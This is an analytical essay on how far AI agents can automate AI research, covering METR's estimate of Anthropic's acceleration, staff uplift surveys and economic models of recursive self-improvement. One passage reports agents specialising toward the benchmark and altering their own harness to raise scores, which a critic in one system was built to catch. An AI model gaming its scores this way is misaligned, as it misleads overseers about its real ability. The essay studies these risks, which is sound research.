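AI systems have uneven abilities, but the weaknesses that matter here are those in AI research itself. An agent that can't fold laundry can still help build its successor. CSET ranks the relevant skills from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting strategy at the top. In January 2026, it knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Many tasks at those levels are what CSET calls "messy", meaning that the instructions are vague, the work depends on a lot of background or on other people, and success is hard to measure.

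How much a weakness slows agents down also depends on how often it comes up. Needing a person's judgment once a month hardly delays them, but agents that need it every hour spend most of the night waiting for someone to wake up. A company therefore doesn't have to make its agents good at every part of AI research, and it can deal with the weak skills in several ways.

**Building verifiers and training environments.** A training environment is a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Agents are already good at producing these, and one employee at CSET's workshop had used them to make about a thousand. *State of play of AI progress*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that companies use popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench as training goals rather than as unseen tests. If so, a rapid rise on a benchmark is weak evidence of general ability, but fairly good evidence that companies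 can improve a skill once they have a score for it.

Judgment is hard to score directly, but later results can sometimes be used to score it. Huxiu describes a method from November 2026, Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning, in which one part of an agent does the tasks, another draws lessons from them, and an editor turns the lessons into a handbook. Training rewards the lesson-drawing and the editing according to how well later tasks go. This trains the agent to decide what is worth remembering, and the method beat its comparison methods on tasks it hadn't trained on. That is encouraging, given how little the agents in the shadow evaluations learned from accurate criticism. But the later results arrive quickly in this method, and they rarely do for a choice of research direction.

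Agents also tend to specialise in whatever the score measures. Another system in Huxiu's survey, RRSI, limits how much an agent may change its harness at once and uses a critic to look for changes aimed at the benchmark. It scored up to 4.3 percentage points higher than unrestrained self-modification on five outside benchmarks. This modest gain came from people noticing the problem and designing a restraint.

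**Agents could make up for weaker research taste by running more experiments.** If one in five of an expert's ideas works and one in fifty of an agent's, the agent needs ten times as many experiments per success. When agents write the code, most of the extra cost is computing. Cheaper implementation speeds up existing kinds of experiments, and the newsletter Turing Post observes that it also makes previously impractical ones worth trying. The best evidence for this approach is Anthropic's experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, though people supplied the problem and the scoring rules.

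Agents did much worse on a harder test, InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). They had to invent a training technique that improves a model as much as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved 15% of its gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. These are early results with a single technique for comparison, and a larger budget might have helped. But the agents could measure their progress, so a missing score doesn't explain the failure, and they seem instead to have lacked a good enough idea.

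More experiments also produce more false successes. Suppose an AI agent tries a thousand ideas, of which 1% are good, using a test that detects 80% of good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of bad ones. About 8 good ideas and 50 bad ones pass, so only 14% of the apparent successes are real. If an expert had chosen the ideas and 20% were good, 80% of the apparent successes would be real. Repeating the test on everything that passed takes only about 58 more tests and raises the agent's 14% to about 72%, but this works only if the bad ideas passed by luck. If they passed because the test has a flaw, they will pass again, and someone has to notice that the results look wrong.

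A model that could predict which ideas will work would make many of those experiments unnecessary. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a system on pairs of competing ideas from published papers, asking it which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The system combined a version of GPT-4.1, trained on about 6,000 such pairs, with a tool for finding related papers. It was right 77% of the time on papers published after the model's training data ended. On a set of language-processing ideas that human experts also judged, the system scored 64.4% and the experts scored 48.9%, about the same as tossing a coin. The experts may have scored low because short descriptions leave out information they rely on, or because researchers are worse at such predictions than they believe.

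The system's accuracy was 63.6% on unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had generated. If it picked the better of each pair at that rate in a knockout tournament among eight ideas, the best idea would survive all three rounds about 26% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. That would roughly halve the number of tries needed to find the best idea, which is useful, but researchers would still need to run experiments. A frontier company could probably do better by training a system on its own records, which include the failures that papers leave out. Models without special training scored no better than chance in 2025, though Anthropic's next-step test suggests that their judgment has improved since.

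All of this concerns which method will score higher on a known benchmark. There is no similar archive of answers for training AI systems to judge whether a benchmark is worth improving on, which is a separate question.

Companies already automate research tasks and leave people the few decisions that remain. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which Turing Post describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people who spend their time setting directions, a single-digit percentage of the work, can each steer far more research than before. By Amdahl's law, a human share of 5% would cap the speed-up at 20 times, which would still be very large.

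Keeping the human share that small is difficult. People make good decisions about a project partly because they have done the work and remember what went wrong. One Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Someone in that position has to read and ask questions before deciding anything, and there is more to read as the agents do more work. To see how much companies really delegate, CSET suggests comparing the computing power they use for experiments designed by people with what they use for experiments designed by AI.

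### Whether automated researchers could fix their own weaknesses

The remaining human work would limit the speed-up less if automated researchers could fix whatever they are bad at. CSET's explosive scenario relies on a similar assumption, that faster progress will soon overcome the tasks that were hard to automate at first.

The argument is circular if fixing a weakness requires the skill the agent lacks. An agent that is bad at reading charts could collect charts, write questions with known answers and train a model on them. None of those steps requires reading charts well, so the agent can fix the weakness. To fix poor research taste, somebody has to decide which training method might improve it, notice when an experiment has misled them, and judge whether the new model's choices are better. If the agent does all this by its own judgment, it is relying on the ability it lacks.

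An agent with flawed judgment can still improve it by using outside information. The results of finished experiments show which ideas worked, whatever the agent believed beforehand, and a predictor like Wen and colleagues' could learn from them. An agent with slightly better predictions would then choose slightly better experiments, whose results could improve its predictions again. This is plausible for judgments that an experiment can settle fairly soon. It is much less plausible for judging which questions matter, because the agent would need a standard of importance and would have to take it from people or from its own flawed judgment.

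AIDE², the research agent that improved its own harness, fits this pattern. Its gains relied on hidden scores that people had set up, and putting an improved agent in charge of the search didn't improve the final result. So far, then, self-repair has extended the use of verifiers and cheap experiments, and it has the same limits they do.

### The dispute over research taste

Anthropic's case that taste matters less than it seems starts from Clark's point that big ideas are rare and most AI progress comes from enlarging systems and fixing what breaks. Anthropic thinks that Claude excels at this kind of work, and that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets results. It adds that taste might be just another ability that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire, like explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

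The usual objection is that choosing problems matters most, and that a system that can't do this is a capable assistant but could not drive progress by itself. Anthropic raises this objection against its own evidence and concedes that it is unclear whether today's training methods could give a system the judgment to choose problems well. It says that more computing power and data might not produce what separates a great researcher from a competent one.

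Incremental research also takes judgment, which weakens the argument that incremental progress makes taste unnecessary. Someone has to choose what to scale up and, when several things break at once, decide which of them matters. Agents fell well short on incremental research in two evaluations. The questions in the shadow evaluations were ordinary conference topics, and the agents still gave up on good approaches too early. InnovationEval required a better training technique, a much smaller advance than the transformer.

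AI systems that lack taste can still speed research up a great deal, as long as people at the companies supply the taste. Amdahl's law limits the speed-up, but if people must still do 10% of the original work, the limit is ten times the old speed. Sceptics often conclude too quickly from AI's lack of taste that it can't speed research up much. The agents need taste of their own only when a company wants to remove the people, or when the agents get so fast that the time people need to think is most of the remaining research time.

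## How much faster AI research has become

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published enough about their own work for outsiders to estimate roughly how much AI had sped it up. Most of their figures describe how much code their engineers produce, how much work they delegate to AI, or how much more productive staff believe AI makes them (their "uplift"). None of these measures progress in AI, and a company can produce far more while progressing only a little faster. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best available evidence because it estimates how fast the company's models were improving.

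### Code and self-reports

Lines of code are the easiest output to count, but they are the weakest evidence that research has become faster. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude's share of merged code rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

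Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company adds that it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which rules out deliberate padding. But when code takes almost no effort to write, people also write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before. For this reason, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guesses that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would still be less than twice as productive. By mid-2026, programmers and their agents were submitting changes to GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, at about 14 times the 2025 rate, but the world's software was surely not improving 14 times as fast.

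Asking people how much AI helps them gets around this problem, at least in principle. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so extra low-value projects shouldn't count. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

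Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a straightforward interpretation of the claim: AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could, without AI, do everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood considers a gain that large very unlikely.

Experimental evidence also suggests that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

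AI tools have improved a great deal since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up experiment, begun in the second half of 2025, in which developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. They also probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. The original slowdown is therefore out of date, but the first trial is still a reason for caution, because developers in it overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold uplift to about 2.7. Nobody knows whether different people using much better tools would make the same error.

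METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers.

### How much work people delegate

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level supervision. The share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published the figure in September (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*) alongside *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that companies regularly disclose how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their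 computing power, and how well people oversee the AI agents.

This is better evidence than a count of code, because it covers research as well as programming and tracks who is directing the work. But it doesn't measure speed. Claude might lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly, or one that nobody would otherwise have done. The measure also has a cut-off, so it can jump even when Claude's ability rises smoothly. If Claude could already do most of the work on many tasks in March but needed close direction for the last part, a modest improvement would have moved them all into the "led" category at once.

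Extending the trend is risky for the same reason. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to hand over as the ones Claude took on first.

Anthropic's economists studied the company's whole workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). They found that in August 2026 agents worked six hours interactively for every hour an employee worked. They also followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is more informative than comparing keen users of AI with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways, but the measured gain would also include the effect of anything else that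 improved at the same time.

But an hour of agent work is worth less than an hour of an employee's time, partly because somebody has to keep track of what the agents did. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Many now build tools to monitor agents instead, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

OpenAI reported similar changes when it announced its automated research intern in September. The intern can carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI had set the goal of building such a system a year earlier, and it declared the goal met based on its own measurements. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

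OpenAI says its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams'. The researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, and the agents take on harder tasks and succeed more often. OpenAI believes this is speeding up research meaningfully, but warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

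### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, comes closest to measuring the acceleration directly. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared its own analyses of AI speed-up and forecasts for a future model. But the team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

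METR accepted no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

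The confidence interval doesn't include uncertainty about how best to analyse the data. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, and it offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its growth look steeper than it was and 1.9 an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to put less weight on the 1.4.

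METR judges overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that most, but not all, of the project's staff held this view.

Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a threshold in its safety policy. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

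METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives roughly the factor of 1.7 that the *AI 2027* forecasters used when they revised their dates. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It also says that factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% applies only to its causes a year later.

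Readers can't check this step because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR concedes that outsiders have to take more on trust than it would like. The missing evidence wouldn't necessarily settle the matter, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

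METR says its estimate of the acceleration could be too low if AI is closer to automating the research than it appears. It could be too high if non-AI factors matter more than METR thinks, or if progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

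Finally, METR is uncertain how well the index reflects ability outside benchmarks. The two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's public index were among the six that fell short of its standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Other explanations for the faster progress

A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread of comments, explains the acceleration without attributing it to help from AI. Progress on the public index had sped up once before, when companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the earlier acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024. It came almost entirely from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

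Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were still too weak. So nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's. If reasoning training had doubled the pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they did originally, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

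METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a better kind of training can produce more progress from the same compute. METR allows for other causes in late 2025, but it thinks AI has since become the main cause, and Anthropic has redacted the reasons. Other companies' models may help settle this question. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents are the main cause, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time.

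The data may also contain a one-off jump. Mowshowitz, who accepts METR's conclusion, concedes that, judging by the public models alone, Mythos could have been a big step up while the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The scores of unreleased models don't fit that explanation. Adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. dprkay notes too that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones, and infers that they are versions of the same underlying models. If so, the data contain fewer independent results than they seem to. A factor of 1.63 would still be a substantial acceleration, so this objection affects the size of METR's estimate more than its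 direction.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the progress

An engineer with limited time writes the most valuable code first, so additional code tends to be worth less. Thomas Kwa of METR used this kind of economic reasoning in a July 2026 note on Anthropic's eightfold rise. Kwa argues that, under standard assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. A simple model shows how eight can shrink to about two. Suppose the value of a researcher's work is

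$$V = C^{a} R^{1-a}$$

where $C$ is the amount of code, $R$ is everything else the researcher does, and $a$ is the importance of code, between 0 and 1. If $C$ rises eightfold and $R$ stays the same, $V$ rises by a factor of $8^{a}$. This is 2 if code accounts for a third of the work's importance and about 2.8 if it accounts for half.

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double progress either, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of this effect in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

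Researchers find better algorithms by testing ideas, which takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, by a factor $L$, then better algorithms arrive only $\sqrt{L}$ times as fast. Better algorithms are in turn only one source of progress. The other is larger training runs, which researchers' extra productivity doesn't speed up. If algorithms normally account for a share $w$ of progress, then

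$$\text{overall speed-up} = (1 - w) + w\sqrt{L}$$

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress has to become 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double, which implies a $w$ between one-half and two-thirds. Applying the formula to the estimates of uplift at Anthropic gives these results:

| Estimate of researchers' uplift | Faster algorithmic progress | Faster overall progress |
|---|---|---|
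| 2 times (Kwa's lower bound, from the eightfold rise in code) | 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.3 times |
| 4 times (staff poll, March 2026) | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 12 times (informal staff reports, autumn 2026) | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Progress may therefore be only 20% to 30% faster even with eight times as much code. The results also depend heavily on assuming that labour and compute matter equally, which nobody has established. If compute matters more, the same uplift produces less progress.

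Cotra works backwards from METR's result and finds that AI would have to make researchers about four to nine times as productive to double the overall rate of progress. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests a tenfold uplift in productivity, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower. This would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams waste effort.

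Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement supports METR's conclusion only weakly, because METR found reports of this kind unreliable in its trial. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling. If reasoning training caused much of it, the uplift could be far smaller. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. That is about what the formula gives for Kwa's lower bound.

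### Looking for faster discovery in public

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, which companies cannot redact, to see whether language models had sped up the rate of discovery. The algorithms series is the most relevant to AI research, because automated researchers would have to produce better algorithms.

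However, a company can keep its best training methods secret, so its research could speed up without any change in the public record. A rise in public discoveries could mean either that AI finds things people would have missed or just that more people are looking because the tools have become cheap.

In April, METR tried a narrower approach, sorting improvements in the NanoGPT Speedrun, the public model-training contest, into those from people and those from agents. The code and time for each record are public, so progress can be measured much more precisely than by counting discoveries. But we may learn little about what speeds up a frontier company from a small model that trains in little more than a minute.

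### People in the loop, and the pace from here

People directed the research in which METR measured the acceleration. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. At OpenAI, people still make the main decisions, including whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also admitted it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

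Progress that has sped up won't necessarily keep accelerating. If the index starts rising twice as fast and then holds that pace, progress has sped up once, whereas a strong enough feedback loop would make the index rise faster each year. nostalgebraist reads the sparse data on Anthropic's models as roughly a straight line both before and after late 2025. But a year of data is too little to rule out a gentle upward curve, and Cotra's point about easy ideas running out suggests that even a steady pace may require more and more help from AI.

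Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, because AI is already better at the work than Davidson had realised and is improving faster. But Davidson is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion after that. In Davidson's view, extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of research without experiments running short of computing power. This counts against the strongest claims about such a limit, but it doesn't show that the pace could double again with the same chips.

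## Whether the gains compound

The gains from automated research compound only if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, even though researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Studies of this question usually use a model that economists built for whole economies, in which more researchers produce better technology but new ideas become harder to find.

### More researchers against harder problems

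Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with a toy example. A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers and a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. Progress then speeds up even though each doubling is harder. The pace stays constant if the work needed exactly doubles each time, and speeds up if it grows by less.

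The general model needs only a little algebra. Let $A$ be the level of the software, meaning how much AI work a company gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let $E$ be the research effort. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c\,E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and a lower value allows for people duplicating each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

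Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. $E$ is then proportional to $A$, and substituting it gives

$$\text{growth rate of } A = c'\,A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = c'\,A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

with a new constant $c'$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, growth speeds up as the software improves. The returns to research effort are $r = \lambda/\beta$, so progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1, stays steady at 1 and fades below 1. When $\lambda = 1$, $r$ is also the number of times software doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles.

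Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta - \lambda}$ times as long as the last. If $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 1.5$, then $\beta$ is two-thirds. Each doubling then needs about 1.59 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 79% as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the next three take about 24, 19 and 15 days.

With $r = 0.7$, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much work as the one before and takes 35% longer. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even so, the software becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson compare that, very roughly, with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, including gains from new hardware. A slowing loop can therefore still produce a year of very fast progress, and that year would come when AI could already do all AI research.

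The accelerating case leads somewhere stranger. If the first doubling takes a time $T$, all the doublings together take

$$T + 0.79\,T + 0.79^2\,T + \cdots = \frac{T}{1 - 0.79} \approx 4.8\,T$$

The equation implies infinitely many doublings in less than five months, which nobody in the field seems to expect. It puts no upper limit on $A$ and treats every improvement as usable in research the moment somebody finds it. Chan and colleagues point out that $r$ must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will run into computational and physical limits. An $r$ above 1 therefore means only that progress accelerates for as long as $r$ stays above 1, and nobody knows how long that is.

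The step that makes $E$ proportional to $A$ also assumes that improvements make a model cheaper to run. Many improvements make models more capable instead, and their effect depends on how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would have little effect on the world. If a brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, the standard model underestimates the feedback from greater capability.

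### Estimating the returns to research

If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, then $E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ must have stayed constant. That requires $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort to equal $\beta$ times the growth rate of software, so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of software}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

Researchers usually measure software by the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Research effort is much harder to measure.

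Eth and Davidson relied on an analysis by Epoch AI that used the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, the median estimate of $r$ was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Similar analyses gave 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need. Eth and Davidson raised their best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out many gains from post-training and new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the final range is consistent with progress either accelerating or fading.

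Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% range is entirely above 1 only for language models, where it is about 1.1 to 3.2. The widest of the three ranges is 0.4 to 2.7.

Counting a field's papers misses the ideas it took from other fields. Modern language models, for example, let information bypass parts of the network through residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research. A count of language papers omits that research, but adding every vision paper would include many that never helped language models. The data on software are also limited. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress, and they suspect that the arrival of reasoning models may have broken the trend.

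They also tried a more direct measure, OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the software tripled in efficiency. In the formula these become continuous growth rates of 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Compute gets a weight of about two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending. If labour gets the remaining third, then

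$$r \approx \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is just below the threshold. But OpenAI also used ideas from universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly. Counting academic research would lower the growth rate of effort and raise $r$.

All these estimates come from periods when researchers' computing power grew every year, but a software-only loop would run on a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, holding it fixed cuts $r$ to a third of its measured value, which puts all their estimates below 1. This correction assumes that extra labour can partly replace missing compute, which nobody has established. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got conflicting results from two versions of their model.

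### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used the paper-count estimates to calculate how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software takes about 76% ($2^{-0.39}$) as long as the last, and the pace rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency, the tenfold rise takes about 17 months. After that, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

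Chan and colleagues say this holds only if AI is doing all the research, $r$ stays at these levels, and no other bottleneck appears. The second condition is demanding because $r$ would have to stay at these levels through 8.5 doublings, which would make the software about 370 times as good on the same chips.

The value of $\lambda$ is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which would mean that adding researchers makes each one more productive. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data can't determine $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. But the 17-month figure depends on the *difference* between the two exponents. The table repeats the calculation with other values. The second and third rows keep the same $r$ with a lower $\lambda$, and the last applies Ho and Whitfill's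 correction for fixed compute.

| $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Software improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 91% | 44 months | 15-million-fold |
| 0.47 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 146% | Never | None is enough |

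The same $r$ could produce a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half or in nearly four years. The slower versions also need far more room for improvement, so they are more likely to reach a limit before the acceleration is tenfold. With the correction for compute, the acceleration disappears. Chan and colleagues left compute out for simplicity and treat it as an open question.

However, the calculation starts from today's pace, and full automation could suddenly increase the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, agents used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Eth and Davidson guessed that such an increase might cut the doubling time from six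 months to one or two months, before any compounding.

That jump might be small at first. The number of researchers is based on the assumption that an expert-level system takes about as much computing to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson warn that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

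### How strong the loop is while people are still involved

Full automation hasn't happened, so Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled a loop in which AI does only part of the research. They looked for the point at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up without any more people or chips. It does so when

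$$\begin{aligned}&(\text{return to research}) \times (\text{gain in research effort from better AI}) \\ &\quad \times (\text{gain in AI capability from better software}) > 1\end{aligned}$$

They set the return to research at 1, because training efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public index on which Anthropic based its own. Judging from past models, a one-point rise takes about 15% more training efficiency. To sustain the acceleration, a model that is one point better must increase research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if Opus 4.8 had made Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

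The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported and spread it over those 16 points:

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

That is 9% per point. The true average is probably lower still, because staff tend to overestimate their uplift and labour is only one input to research. The fourfold figure is also for a different model, Mythos Preview.

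The loop could now be much stronger than its average strength. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. The threshold is also uncertain. In one of the estimates they cite, training efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed.

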